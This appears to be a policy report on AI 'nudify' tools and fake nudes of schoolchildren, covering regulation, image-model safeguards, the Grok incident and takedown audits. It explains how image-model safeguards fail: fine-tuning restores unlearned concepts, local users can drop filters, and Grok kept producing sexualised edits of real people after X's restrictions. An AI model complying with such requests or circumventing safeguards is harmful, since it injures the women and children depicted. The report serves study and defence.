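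Some users went elsewhere. eSafety reported in May 2026 that Australian traffic to another service had risen sharply over the previous six months, reaching nearly 40,000 visits a month by March. Even if all 40,000 visits were displaced by the first action, they would account for 40 percent of the lost traffic. The first action would have achieved nothing only if other services had gained the remaining 60,000 visits a month.

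eSafety's release *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia* reports that the seven most used services previously drew hundreds of thousands of visits a month, but it does not break this traffic down by service and month. The figures also leave out phone apps and anyone who used a VPN to appear to be abroad. Those visits may therefore have had a net fall of up to 60 percent, or no fall at all.

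The Australian case is more persuasive because the regulator followed the traffic. In May it ordered a service with 50,000 visits a month, apparently the same one, to keep children out within 14 days. That service and two associated ones withdrew. Another received an order in early June and promised to comply. eSafety says the seven most used services have now all left or taken steps to follow the rules. It can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million and order search engines to stop listing a service that refuses.

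The first three services later came back under new owners, with age checks. If the checks work, a 14-year-old can no longer use the services to make fakes of his classmates, but an adult who wants fakes of a child or a former girlfriend can still log in.

British law has required sites with pornographic content to check visitors' ages since 25 July 2025. When the institute tested 181 nudify sites on 1 April 2026, 163 opened from Britain, and only two of those had a real age check. Another 61 had only a button for visitors to click, and 100 had no check. Ofcom, the British regulator, had fined one nudify operator £50,000 the previous November. The Australian rule was not obviously stricter than the British one, but the Australian regulator wrote to the most-used services and then to the next most used.

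### Laws that ban the tools

Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, goes further by making it a crime to supply nudification tools. Anyone could repeat the institute's test from four weeks earlier to find out how many of the 163 sites still open from a British connection. Even if the number fell sharply, they would need to check whether people were reaching the tools through VPNs or new domains.

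Australia's parliament passed its own measure in November 2026 (So 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). eSafety can now order the removal or blocking of apps and sites designed or used predominantly to make fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. The word "predominantly" excludes ordinary photo editors and probably many of the 135 apps in the October test, which mostly do other things.

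These bans and Minnesota's are months old at most, and no published data yet show an effect from any of them. Their main advantage over the older approach is that a regulator no longer has to show that a particular child got past an age check or that a particular image went online.

### Would a little friction stop a schoolboy?

Regulators who take this approach expect it to stop only some users. eSafety's commissioner talks of adding "friction", meaning extra cost and effort. The idea is that a boy acting on a dare will give up if the obvious search fails, while a committed user will look for another tool.

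If this is right, traffic is a poor guide to the benefit. In an invented month, 900 casual boys each make one fake of a classmate and 100 committed users make 20 fakes each, for a total of 2,900 images. If friction stops half the casual boys and none of the committed users, the total falls by 450 images, or 16 percent, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise, even though the number of classmates in the casual boys' fakes has halved.

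Several findings support the idea. Young makers mostly found the tools on mainstream services, and many said they acted out of curiosity or on a dare. People who cannot make an image themselves have few substitutes, since hardly any requests on 4chan led to one. In Lang and colleagues' study of age checks on pornography sites, some people switched to a site without checks, but searches probably fell overall. Committed users seem to need commercial tools least. On 4chan, 30 percent of reactions to links for commercial nudify products were negative, while about 90 percent of reactions to files for making images at home were positive.

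Committed users are hard to stop. The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a Columbus man, had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, according to NCOSE. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph*, which followed the trade from August 2025 to March 2026, describes the services as tenacious and adaptive in the face of regulation and platform moderation.

A better objection is that a few persistent boys, rather than many casual ones, may account for most victims in school cases. The two boys charged in Lancaster County had made images of about 60 girls. If such cases account for most victims, obstacles that stop only casual users will prevent many small incidents but few large ones. Nobody knows how many victims each maker typically has, and a survey question asking makers how many people they had targeted would help to find out.

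Removing apps might also send some boys to forums where they learn to do worse. Of the 71 named 4chan users whom Medeiros and colleagues saw start to post their own fakes, 40 had first dealt with someone who gave out instructions. Most boys who lose an app would presumably not bother to seek out such forums, which were open to them before, but the risk is a reason for regulators to watch where blocked users go.

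Free trials are the biggest weakness of action against suppliers. As long as dozens of apps and sites offer a first picture free, a boy who loses access to one can find another in a few minutes. The measures would probably have to reach most of the easily found tools at about the same time, and keep reaching them, before finding one took enough effort to matter. Australia has come closest to doing this.

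### The cost to lawful adult content

Every third party in the chain also serves people who do nothing wrong, and payment firms have done the least to separate them from wrongdoers. Their objections to Civitai covered explicit AI images in general, including those of invented people. In July 2025, under pressure from payment firms, the games site itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. Adult performers, artists and sex educators can lose their income this way without breaking any law, and they usually have no court or regulator to appeal to. Medeiros and colleagues favour stricter rules for payment firms and model hosts, but warn that overly restrictive rules can do unintended harm, citing online age verification as an example.

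Most of this damage comes from rules that target sexual content, when the wrong is using a real person's photograph without consent. Civitai's likeness rule is narrower in that it allows images of invented people, but it also removes harmless portraits and parody. The better rule is to ban tools that turn an uploaded photograph of a clothed person into a nude. Stores can test for this directly, as the Tech Transparency Project did with AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist, so nobody's image was at risk. An app of adult drawings or a dating service would pass. Apple and Google could run the same test on every image editor submitted to their stores and repeat it after each update.

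## Safeguards in image models: laboratory tests and the case of Grok

App stores can test whether an app undresses people, but the ability to do it comes from the image model behind the app. Developers can try to build models that cannot make fake nudes, or add checks that block such images. Laboratory tests suggest that these safeguards help somewhat while the developer runs the model, but very little once users can download it. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, kept producing sexualised pictures of real people after X restricted it. No study has measured whether any of these safeguards reduced the number of children harmed.

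### Where a developer can step in

An image model learns from millions or billions of captioned pictures and stores what it learns as a long list of numbers called weights. To make a new picture, it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by a written request and sometimes an uploaded photograph. The developer of a hosted service keeps the weights and lets users only send requests, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights.

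| Stage | Safeguard | What changes once a user holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Remove abuse images and other sexual images from the data | The user can train the model further on what is missing |
| Before training | Keep children out of data that contains adult sexual content | The same |
| After training | Make the finished model lose a concept, such as nudity | Further training can bring the concept back |
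| In use | Check each request and each finished picture | The user can run the model without the checks |
| After release | Set rules for sites that share models | Copies already downloaded stay where they are |

Purpose-built nudify tools largely escape the first three safeguards because, as Pfefferkorn notes, their makers deliberately train them on pornographic images. Pfefferkorn also found that the tools do not consistently prohibit uploading pictures of children, in their terms or in practice. Safeguards in general-purpose models can still matter to a school case because they determine whether a boy can get the same picture from a mainstream service already on his phone.

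### Abuse images in the training data

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B, a public list of links to about 5.8 billion captioned pictures. Developers had used parts of it to train some of the most popular open-weight image models. Thiel compared the list with hashes of known abuse images, looked for pictures similar to the matches, and ran image-classification software, finding many hundreds of known abuse images. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not look at the abuse images but reported the matches to NCMEC, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed them where it could.

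The non-profit that compiled the list, also called LAION, had filtered it before publication. Judging by public chats that 404 Media read, LAION's leaders knew that abuse images might have got in. LAION withdrew the list at once, telling Fortune (2023) that it had "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content". Eight months later LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, after comparing every entry with 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations. It found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 working links that Stanford had reported, and many of the other matched links were probably dead. LAION also dropped about 65 million entries that its software rated as almost certainly unsafe and whose captions raised suspicion, and 176 million from a stricter version. It concluded that automatic filters cannot guarantee a clean list and that developers should also use hash lists from expert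 organisations.

The clean-up was worth doing for the children in those pictures, whose abuse had become training material. It probably does much less to protect a girl whose classmate uses an image tool to make sexual images of her. The matches were only about one in 2.6 million entries, and a model can produce abuse images without having been trained on them, by combining elements of other images. Fortune reported that Stanford's researchers thought the abuse images probably influenced what models could produce, but no experiment has isolated that influence.

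Removing all sexual images from the training data is more thorough and can work if the removal is complete. Ding and colleagues cite a 2019 undressing app that could not make pictures of men because its developers had trained it only on women. At larger scale, removal is rarely complete. The developers of one well-known family of open-weight image models left out the images that software rated most likely to be sexual, but researchers later showed that the models could still produce explicit pictures.

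### Keeping children out of the data

Because models combine concepts, the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human advise developers to keep children out of any training data that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) seems to have been the first study to test the idea.

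The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding pictures of children. The best caught 93.9 percent of the pictures that contained a child, but it also flagged 35 percent of those that did not. If 7 percent of a two-billion-picture dataset showed a child, that method would leave about 8.5 million pictures of children in the data. Checking two billion pictures one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method, though a company with enough computers could divide up the work.

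Creţu and colleagues then trained image models on two public datasets, once with all the pictures and once after automatically removing those of children. Making CSAM is a crime even in a laboratory, so they tested whether the models could produce a stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Glasses, like nudity, change how a person looks and can make it harder to recognise a child. Paid raters judged whether each picture showed one.

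The researchers measured difficulty by counting attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

They define Q as the smallest n for which this chance reaches 95 percent. If 23 percent of attempts succeed, Q is 12. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, Q is about 30,000. An operator could notice an account that made thousands of suspicious attempts, but 12 attempts look like ordinary use.

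| Model and user | Q, smaller dataset | Q, larger dataset | Average age the raters saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures, simple requests | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 and 7.4 |
| Children removed, simple requests | 12 | 9 | 15.0 and 15.4 |
| Children removed, requests refined by software | 9 | 7 | 14.6 and 13.9 |
| Children removed, then brief further training | Baseline plus 1 | Same as baseline | 11.3 and 9.9 |

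Removal made the task harder, but 12 attempts is a very low barrier. Its main effect was to make the children in the pictures look older. That may matter to an adult offender who wants pictures of young children, but it does not protect a 15-year-old girl, and most victims in school cases are teenagers.

Another of their experiments is closer to a school case. The researchers trained the models further on a few photographs of one child, and ran the test with three child actors who had become famous after the datasets were collected. Removing children from the original data did not measurably change whether the model could then show that child wearing glasses. The test was small, with 30 pictures in each condition and five raters from the research group, so it could have missed a modest effect.

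Better detection would not solve the problem for open-weight models. Creţu and colleagues simulated perfect removal by testing an existing open-weight model on a cartoon character created after the model was trained. At first, no request produced the character. After further training on pictures of it, the model showed the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. A user with the weights can therefore train a model to produce something that its original data never contained.

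Removal also has side effects. On one dataset, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, and on both datasets, its pictures of mothers looked older. An earlier team removed all people, including adults, and then could not get the model to draw any person. That would stop fake nudes, but few customers would want a general image model that cannot draw people.

### Making a finished model lose a concept

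Retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive for most developers, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a single concept from a finished model, which they call unlearning. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) describes two early approaches. In one, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a working copy to move away from what the frozen copy would draw for the unwanted word. In the other, the developer calculates a direct change to the parts of the model that connect words with regions of the picture.

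Both approaches work mainly on the link between a word and an image, but users can describe the same thing in many ways. SafeGen, which another team proposed in 2024, instead removes the model's internal visual representations of sexually explicit content, so the choice of words should matter less.

Tests of these methods often find that the model can still produce the concept, though less easily. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) compares the model before and after ordinary unlearning and finds that unlearning weakens the main route to the concept but leaves smaller ones. A request that looks safe in one test may still produce the concept when the model starts from different random noise. If 2 percent of starting points do so, a developer who tests the request once has a 98 percent chance of missing the fault, but a user who makes 100 pictures has an 87 percent chance of getting the concept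 at least once. Test results are therefore of little use unless they state how many times the researchers repeated each request.

Newer methods do better against users who try to get round them. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that changes only the parts of the model most involved in a concept. It reduces the share of successful attacks by up to 14 times compared with competing methods, with little damage to other pictures. The practical value depends on the starting success rate. A 14-fold cut lowers a rate of 70 percent to 5 percent, where Q is 59, and a rate of 7 percent to 0.5 percent, where Q is about 600. A hosted service that combined a 0.5 percent rate with limits on suspicious accounts could have a fairly strong defence.

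*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that concepts removed from an image model return when someone trains it further, even on unrelated pictures. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model to teach it a new drawing style may accidentally restore its ability to generate nudity. The proposed remedy blocks the weight changes most likely to restore the concept. In the paper's example, a painter's style that the researchers had removed did not return during later training on other pictures.

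Removing a concept from a model is useful against accidents, but a determined user would train the model on what the developer had removed. Creţu and colleagues' test with a cartoon character shows how hard this is to stop. Perfect unlearning would leave a model as if it had never seen the concept, and such a model can still learn it. A lasting defence would have to make the model resist learning the concept. *GIFT* (2025) tries to do this by immunising image models against malicious further training.

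Creţu and colleagues suggest that such work should make restoring the concept through further training cost about as much as training the whole model from scratch. Restoring it currently takes less than an hour on rented equipment.

### Checks on requests and on finished pictures

A hosted service can check the request before the model runs and the picture before the user sees it. It can also refuse uploads that appear to show a child, limit the number of attempts and close accounts. These checks are easier to change than the model, and an operator can correct a mistake the same day.

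Safeguards in image models are imperfect even at large companies. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED investigation that found people had used two leading chatbots to turn photographs of women into pictures of them in bikinis. Companies also disagree about what to allow, and some have added modes for erotic content. A service that allows sexual pictures of invented adults has to tell them apart from sexual pictures of real people.

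Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) point out in *Deepfakes on Demand* that checks of this kind make fakes harder to produce with closed models. The same checks are often useless for open-weight models, they explain, because users who run a model on their own computer can run it without them. A published safety filter therefore works only when users choose to keep it. It is still worth publishing because it helps companies that build lawful products on open-weight models.

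### Rules on sites that share models

Few users retrain a model themselves. Most download a version that someone else has altered, so the sites that host these versions have some control that the original developer has lost.

Hawkins and colleagues studied the two largest sites, Civitai and Hugging Face, up to December 2024. On Civitai, they counted 34,439 models that uploaders had labelled as showing a "celebrity". Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times, an average of about 433 each. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also classified by hand a sample of models from two popular open-weight families. Of the roughly 2,000 that imitated a real person, 96 percent imitated women. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when developers released the newer family.

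Hugging Face forbade models of identifiable people without their consent. Civitai forbade sexual pictures of real people on its own pages but at that time allowed models that imitated them, a policy it changed in May 2025. In the sample, 197 of 5,158 models on Hugging Face (3.8 percent) imitated a real person, compared with 1,884 of 10,191 on Civitai (18.5 percent). Hugging Face's stricter rule may account for some of this gap, but the comparison cannot show how much, because Hugging Face mainly serves researchers and programmers and the team applied a different minimum number of downloads on each site.

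Enforcement seems to have worked better for models of children. Civitai banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model made for that purpose. The site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models adapted for making CSAM and was removing five to ten a month. The researchers judged models by their names and descriptions without generating images, so they would have missed a disguised model. Offenders also get models elsewhere. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet mentions an anonymous web page with links to altered models that imitated 128 named victims of child sexual abuse.

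A small group of uploaders supplied many of the models. One person uploaded 975 of the 34,439 models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders contributed only one. Hawkins and colleagues therefore suggest banning the most active uploaders as well as deleting models.

### Testing without breaking the law

Image companies cannot test their safeguards against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by trying to make them fail, because a test that found a fault would produce an illegal picture. As a result, developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a correction has worked, according to a memorandum on Britain's Crime and Policing Bill published by the UK Parliament.

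Researchers have used stand-ins instead, such as the child in glasses, the cartoon character and the painter's style. Hawkins and colleagues avoided the problem by studying only the descriptions of models. Each stand-in can mislead. The test with glasses may overstate the risk, because a few pictures of children in glasses probably remain in any filtered dataset, while pictures that combine children and nudity should be far rarer. The small models that Creţu and colleagues could afford to train may understate it, since larger commercial models are better at combining concepts. Nobody can say which error is larger without a direct test.

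Britain has passed the Crime and Policing Act, which makes it a crime to adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimised for making CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. The Act also contains a "technology testing defence", under which ministers can let approved organisations hold such models for purposes such as testing. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that the defence also covers tests for non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography. Companies could therefore test for fake nudes of adults and children under one set of rules.

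The defence depends on ministers writing regulations. In July 2026 DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, reported that only certain provisions of the Act had come into force on 29 June. The official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) marked the offence on image generators as "prospective", which means ministers still had to bring it into force. No results from authorised tests seem to be public yet. The most useful result would be r, the share of attempts that succeed, measured for each of the main hosted services and again after each change.

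### Grok: the launch and the restrictions

Since December 2024, X users have been able to call on xAI's chatbot, Grok, in public conversations, and it replies in the same thread. In December 2025, xAI added image editing, which let users ask Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted. A single public request could then both create a fake image and publish it.

Users made many sexualised pictures of women and girls. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people, including minors, in the weeks after the launch. Bloomberg reported in a headline on 7 January 2026 that the rate was thousands of images an hour. The figures are compatible, since 5,000 an hour is a million in a little over eight days.

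On 9 January, X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced technical restrictions meant to stop users from putting real people into revealing clothing. The European Commission also opened an investigation into X. Lefkowitz, a researcher who audited 43 incidents, argued that the first restriction merely made users pay for the feature and left the risk in place.

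### What the Delft researchers measured

In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou of Delft University of Technology measured what happened after the restrictions. X had refused their request for data under the European Union's Digital Services Act, so they collected about 2 million public conversations through X's website, at random times of day, between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had produced a picture in 51,477 of these conversations, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures from 50,041.

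They used an AI model to flag conversations in which a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher read all 2,643 flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user wrote as if they were the person in the picture. Excluding these lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

This range reflects only uncertainty about consent. The AI model may also have missed cases, and the researchers probably understate how many. In a check of 200 conversations, the model found about 98 percent of the cases that human judges identified. Half of the 200 were conversations it had not flagged, so the result implies that it missed about one case in those 100. If the same share held across all 47,398 unflagged conversations, the model would have missed about 470 cases, and including them would raise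 the rate from 3 to 4 percent. This estimate is very rough because it rests on one miss, and the true number could be close to zero or about five times as high.

Another gap is the 1,436 conversations whose pictures had disappeared, since X or the users may have deleted the worst pictures. If all 1,436 had contained a sexualised picture, the rate would have been 5.8 percent, which is the highest it could be after accounting for this gap alone.

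Even so, the study shows that the January restrictions did not stop the abuse. Sexualised pictures of real people appeared throughout the five weeks, usually in a few percent of image conversations and in just over 6 percent on one day. Most requests were gradual edits to an ordinary photograph, and three-quarters of the confirmed conversations combined two or more kinds of change. A check that looks only for explicit words or for nudity in the finished picture would miss many of these cases. Fontana and colleagues recommend that X check the original picture, the request and the result together before Grok posts anything.

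Intimate edits of real people are hard to identify reliably. When three human judges classified the same conversations, their agreement was substantial but far from complete. They disagreed about whether the person was real, whether the original and edited pictures showed the same person, and whether the result was intimate. A company that refused doubtful cases would block some harmless pictures, but wrongly refusing a costume edit does far less damage than wrongly allowing an intimate fake of a real person.

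About 81 percent of the people targeted appeared to be women or girls. The researchers classified about 23 percent as private individuals, though their software agreed with human judges on people's public role only 52 percent of the time. They did not classify the targets by age, so the study cannot show how many were children, let alone classmates.

### Why the estimates cannot show a fall

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of millions of images in a few weeks cannot be compared with the Delft researchers' figure of about 1,500 conversations in five weeks. The Center estimated a total number of images across X, while the Delft researchers estimated a share of conversations in a sample. They did not know how many images Grok produced in total, so they could not convert that share into a comparable total. The 3 percent figure also cannot be treated as the rate that the restrictions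 achieved.

The two groups also counted different things. The Delft count required both an explicit request for a sexualised picture of a real person and a picture that fulfilled it, and a single conversation can contain several images. It excluded private use of Grok and deleted conversations. Data collection began after the restrictions, so there is no earlier period to compare with, and Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the abuse rose, fell or stayed the same.

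Even if the share of sexualised fakes were measured the same way before and after the subscription rule, comparing the two figures could mislead. If users made 10 million pictures in the month before the rule and 1 million in the month after, and 3 percent were sexualised fakes in both months, the share would stay the same while the number of fakes fell from 300,000 to 30,000. The share could also fall while the number of fakes rose, if harmless use grew faster.

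X could answer the question by counting requests, refusals and finished pictures in its records for each week from December 2025, and the European Commission could require it to do so. Researchers would also need to know whether people whom Grok refused went to nudify sites instead. Traffic to those sites in January 2026 could help show this, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

### Hosted services, new releases and copies already downloaded

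Operators of hosted services can do the most because they can keep correcting their safeguards and can act against individual users. The Delft data suggest how much acting against users could achieve. The 1,526 confirmed conversations came from 839 users, about 4 percent of those who had asked Grok for pictures. Nine of these users accounted for a fifth of the cases, an average of about 34 each, and the 170 repeat offenders accounted for 56 percent. If X had stopped each of the 170 after a first offence, more than 680 cases, or 45 percent, would not have happened, assuming that the users did not return under other names. X had limited Grok's image features to paying subscribers, so returning would have required at least another subscription.

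The other 669 users did it once, as far as the sample shows. Closing accounts cannot prevent a first offence, so the check before publication still matters most for a boy who makes a single fake on a dare. A company can also delay launching a feature until such a check works. X introduced its technical restrictions weeks after the launch, when the pictures had spread.

For a new open-weight model, the developer's last chance to reduce the risk is before release. Cleaning the training data and removing concepts can make the published model less useful to people who do not know how to alter it, and perhaps less useful for making images of young-looking children. But one skilled person can undo this and share the result. Each celebrity model was downloaded 433 times on average, which shows how quickly one person's work reaches others. Rules at hosting sites therefore matter as much as the developer's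 safeguards. A developer who expects serious misuse can also keep the model as a hosted service, but this gives up the privacy, research and low-cost access that open weights provide.

Companies cannot add safeguards to models that people have already downloaded. After the Stanford report, Thiel called on companies to withdraw "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. In August 2024 Runway ML removed from Hugging Face an older, lightly filtered model that Stanford had called the most popular one for explicit images. Hawkins and colleagues later found that an older model from the same family was still being downloaded there more than 3 million times a month. Withdrawal may make a model harder for newcomers to find, but it does not affect existing copies. Britain's new possession offence could apply to people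 who keep a model optimised for CSAM, but not to those who have an ordinary older model they have not adapted.

Pupils mostly use ready-made apps, so checks on mainstream hosted services probably matter more in school cases than safeguards in open-weight models, except where nudify toolmakers build on those models.

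## Removing images: audits of reporting systems and tests of hash-matching

Once someone has posted a fake, safeguards in the image model can no longer help the girl in it, so what remains is to remove the copies and stop new ones from being posted. In the best audit so far, X removed every fake nude within 25 hours when it was reported under copyright law, and none within three weeks when it was reported under X's own rules. American law now also penalises platforms that don't act on nudity reports within 48 hours, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether they meet that deadline. Hash-matching recognises ordinary copies almost perfectly, but many of the copies in a school case probably never reach a system that checks for them.

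### Fifty pictures on X

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, ran an outside test of X's reporting system. They used AI to make nude pictures of five invented adult women and checked with face-recognition and image-search tools that none resembled a real person. They posted each picture ten times, using ten new accounts. They then reported 25 of the 50 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity and the other 25 through its copyright form, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 American law that makes websites remove copied work when the owner complains.

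X removed all 25 posts in the copyright group, taking about 13 hours for the fastest and 20 hours on average. It also temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. The other 25 posts stayed up for the full 21 days. X never answered those reports and took no action against the accounts, although its policy called for immediate and permanent suspension.

X probably handled the 25 posts in each group as five batches, one for each woman, because in the copyright group it removed all of a woman's posts within minutes of each other. Counted this way, it removed all five batches in the copyright group and none of the five in the other group. If five of the ten batches had been removed at random, a split this complete would occur less than 1 percent of the time, in two of the 252 possible combinations. The true removal rate in the other group could still be well above zero. With only five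 decisions, a rate of 45 percent would produce no removals about one time in 20.

X's nudity form also asked for official identification, which an invented woman cannot have and some 14-year-olds do not have. X may therefore have treated the researchers' nudity reports as incomplete. But it never asked for more information, although it did when the researchers sent a short copyright message in a trial run.

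Nobody can lawfully repeat the audit with images of children, which is its main limitation for school cases. A report about a 14-year-old might get a better response. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, a blog post published on the day the removal duty began, notes that American companies must promptly report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it. X had no such duty for the adults in the audit's images. The posts also had only about eight views each, and X might respond faster to a picture that was spreading.

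In another trial run, the team reported one of two identical posts, and X did not remove the other, even when the same account had posted both. If 30 classmates had posted a girl's picture, she would have had to find and report all 30 posts. The Take It Down Act is meant to end this by requiring platforms to look for known identical copies.

### Copyright notices beyond X

Copyright complaints are less effective outside a large American platform. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, took 1,564 copyright notices about intimate images from Lumen, a Harvard archive of takedown requests. They checked daily, for up to 61 days, whether the listed pages were still online and whether they still appeared in Google Search.

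| Where and how people complained | Gone within 48 hours | Still there at the end |
|---|---|---|
| X, copyright form | 100% | 0% |
| X, nudity form | 0% | 100% after 21 days |
| Pages on websites, copyright notice | 4% | 53% after 61 days |
| Google Search results, copyright notice | About 10% | Under 0.1% after 61 days |

The 4 percent probably understates how often websites comply. Lumen receives notices from companies such as Google, not from most sites that host the pictures. People often write to Google only after a site has ignored them, so sites that complied at once would rarely appear in the sample. The date of the notice may also be weeks after the victim first complained to the site. The Google figures are more reliable because Google received those notices itself. Google took a median of 11.7 days to delist a page, but it delisted nearly all of them.

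Nearly all the notices (1,514) concerned commercial material, such as a performer's paid videos, and only 50 concerned private images. In a larger set of notices from 2012 to 2024, the sites most often reported for private images were small. A small site abroad faces little risk from an American law, which is also a problem for the Take It Down Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that the forum with the clearest growth in fakes honours neither kind of request.

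Most victims of AI-generated intimate images cannot use copyright to have them removed, because it belongs to whoever took the original photograph. A woman who filmed herself can claim copyright, but a girl cannot if a classmate took the photograph or it is a portrait from the school's website. If the boy started from her own selfie, she has a claim to the selfie, but the law on AI images made from other people's pictures is unsettled. A copyright complaint also requires her name, postal address and email address, which X passes to the person who posted the picture. The Michigan team could use this route only because it had made the pictures and could link to an original.

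### Half a year of the 48-hour duty

Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026, the day the duty began, and found a way to report AI fakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some forms did not mention AI. On five of the 16, including Apple's, Indicator found no form for people without an account, though two of the five promised one from 19 May. Parents need such a form, as does a girl whose picture is circulating on a service she does not use. A Cornell student's review cited by Indicator found that advertisements for paid services can push the free forms down the search results, which makes them harder to find.

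A form is weak evidence of removal, however. X had a nudity form in 2024, and the Michigan team's reports through it achieved nothing.

The FTC wrote to 15 large companies in May to remind them of the duty. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the agency advised companies to let people request removal directly from the offending post and to give each request a number so that victims can track it. The agency also opened a website for complaints. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still asked the public to report platforms that missed the deadline.

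The FTC seems to have brought no public case under the removal duty. In its May letters to 12 nudify sites, it said the letters were not a formal finding that anyone broke the law. NCOSE cites the seizure of two domains as proof that the government is enforcing the Act, but shutting down a site devoted to fakes does not show whether an ordinary platform acts on a schoolgirl's removal request within 48 hours. In Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), advocates predicted that companies would not comply properly without court cases.

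The absence of cases could mean that platforms are complying, that few victims know where to complain, or that investigations take longer than six months. If 25 real women sent X the same reports it ignored in 2024, X ignored them again, and the FTC counted each as one violation, X could owe up to $1.3 million. But Pfefferkorn told Indicator that she expects platforms close to the administration, X in particular, to face few consequences whatever they do.

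Platforms could answer much of this by publishing figures, but the Act does not require them to. Techdirt lists what they should report, including the number of requests, the shares that were rejected and that involved minors, the average time to removal and the number of pictures later restored. No platform seems to have published these figures yet. Reports on the first half of 2026 would cover only six weeks of the removal duty, so the first useful ones should come in early 2027.

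The share of requests rejected will matter most. The 48-hour deadline starts only when a platform receives a valid request, and the platform itself first decides which requests are valid. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 requests, rejects 400 as incomplete and removes the pictures in the other 600 within two days. It can truthfully report that it met every deadline, even though it removed nothing in response to 40 percent of requests.

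Researchers should also repeat the Michigan audit, but with a different design, because the Act requires a signed request and an invented woman cannot sign one. They could recruit people who are about to make real requests and record when each picture comes down. The FTC's advice to number every request would make this easy.

### Removing too much

Many civil-liberties groups opposed the removal duty because they expected it to make platforms take down lawful pictures. A platform that leaves up a picture it should have removed risks a fine, but the Act protects it if it wrongly removes one in good faith. The Act does not require platforms to offer appeals or penalise dishonest requests. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that this encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries most about trans people, sex workers who willingly publish pictures of themselves, and political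 speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law for himself.

The Michigan audit gives this objection some support. X removed 25 of 25 pictures after copyright complaints from accounts with no profile, on behalf of women who did not exist. The complaints were genuine in that the team had made the pictures, but X had little means of knowing that. A law that gets pictures removed quickly after honest complaints will probably also do so when the complaint is false. In Hindi (2026), *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, Li Qiwei, the audit's lead author, argues that legal pressure works where platform goodwill does not, but also warns of collateral damage.

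I think the objection is much weaker for images of minors. A platform has no good reason to host a nude of a real 14-year-old, no matter who asks for its removal or why, so nearly all the harm from hasty decisions involves pictures of adults. The remedy there is to add a right of appeal, a duty to restore lawful pictures and a penalty for knowingly false requests, all of which the Act lacks. None of these would slow down the first removal. The number of wrongful removals is unknown because only the platforms can count them.

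### How a perceptual hash works

To remove copies of a picture, a platform needs to recognise them. PDQ, a widely used perceptual hash, does this with a fingerprint of 256 ones and zeros. Facebook, now Meta, announced in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) that it was making PDQ available to everyone, hoping that smaller companies and non-profits would use it.

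The software shrinks the picture to a small grey square and calculates 256 numbers that describe its broad pattern of light and dark. It then creates a fingerprint by writing a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others. With only four numbers, 9, 2, 7 and 4, the median would be 5.5 and the fingerprint 1010. Saving the picture in another format might change the numbers to 8.8, 2.1, 7.2 and 4.1, but the fingerprint would stay the same.

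To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their fingerprints differ, which is called the Hamming distance. Two unrelated pictures should agree about half the time by luck, so the expected distance is 128. pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the documentation for an independent version of the software, cites Meta's recommendation to treat a distance of 31 or less as a match. With invented distances, a platform that holds the hash of one fake might see this:

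| New upload | Differing bits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same fake, saved in another format | 2 | Match |
| The same fake, reduced in size | 8 | Match |
| A new fake of the same girl, from a different photograph | 118 | No match |
| Somebody's holiday picture | 130 | No match |

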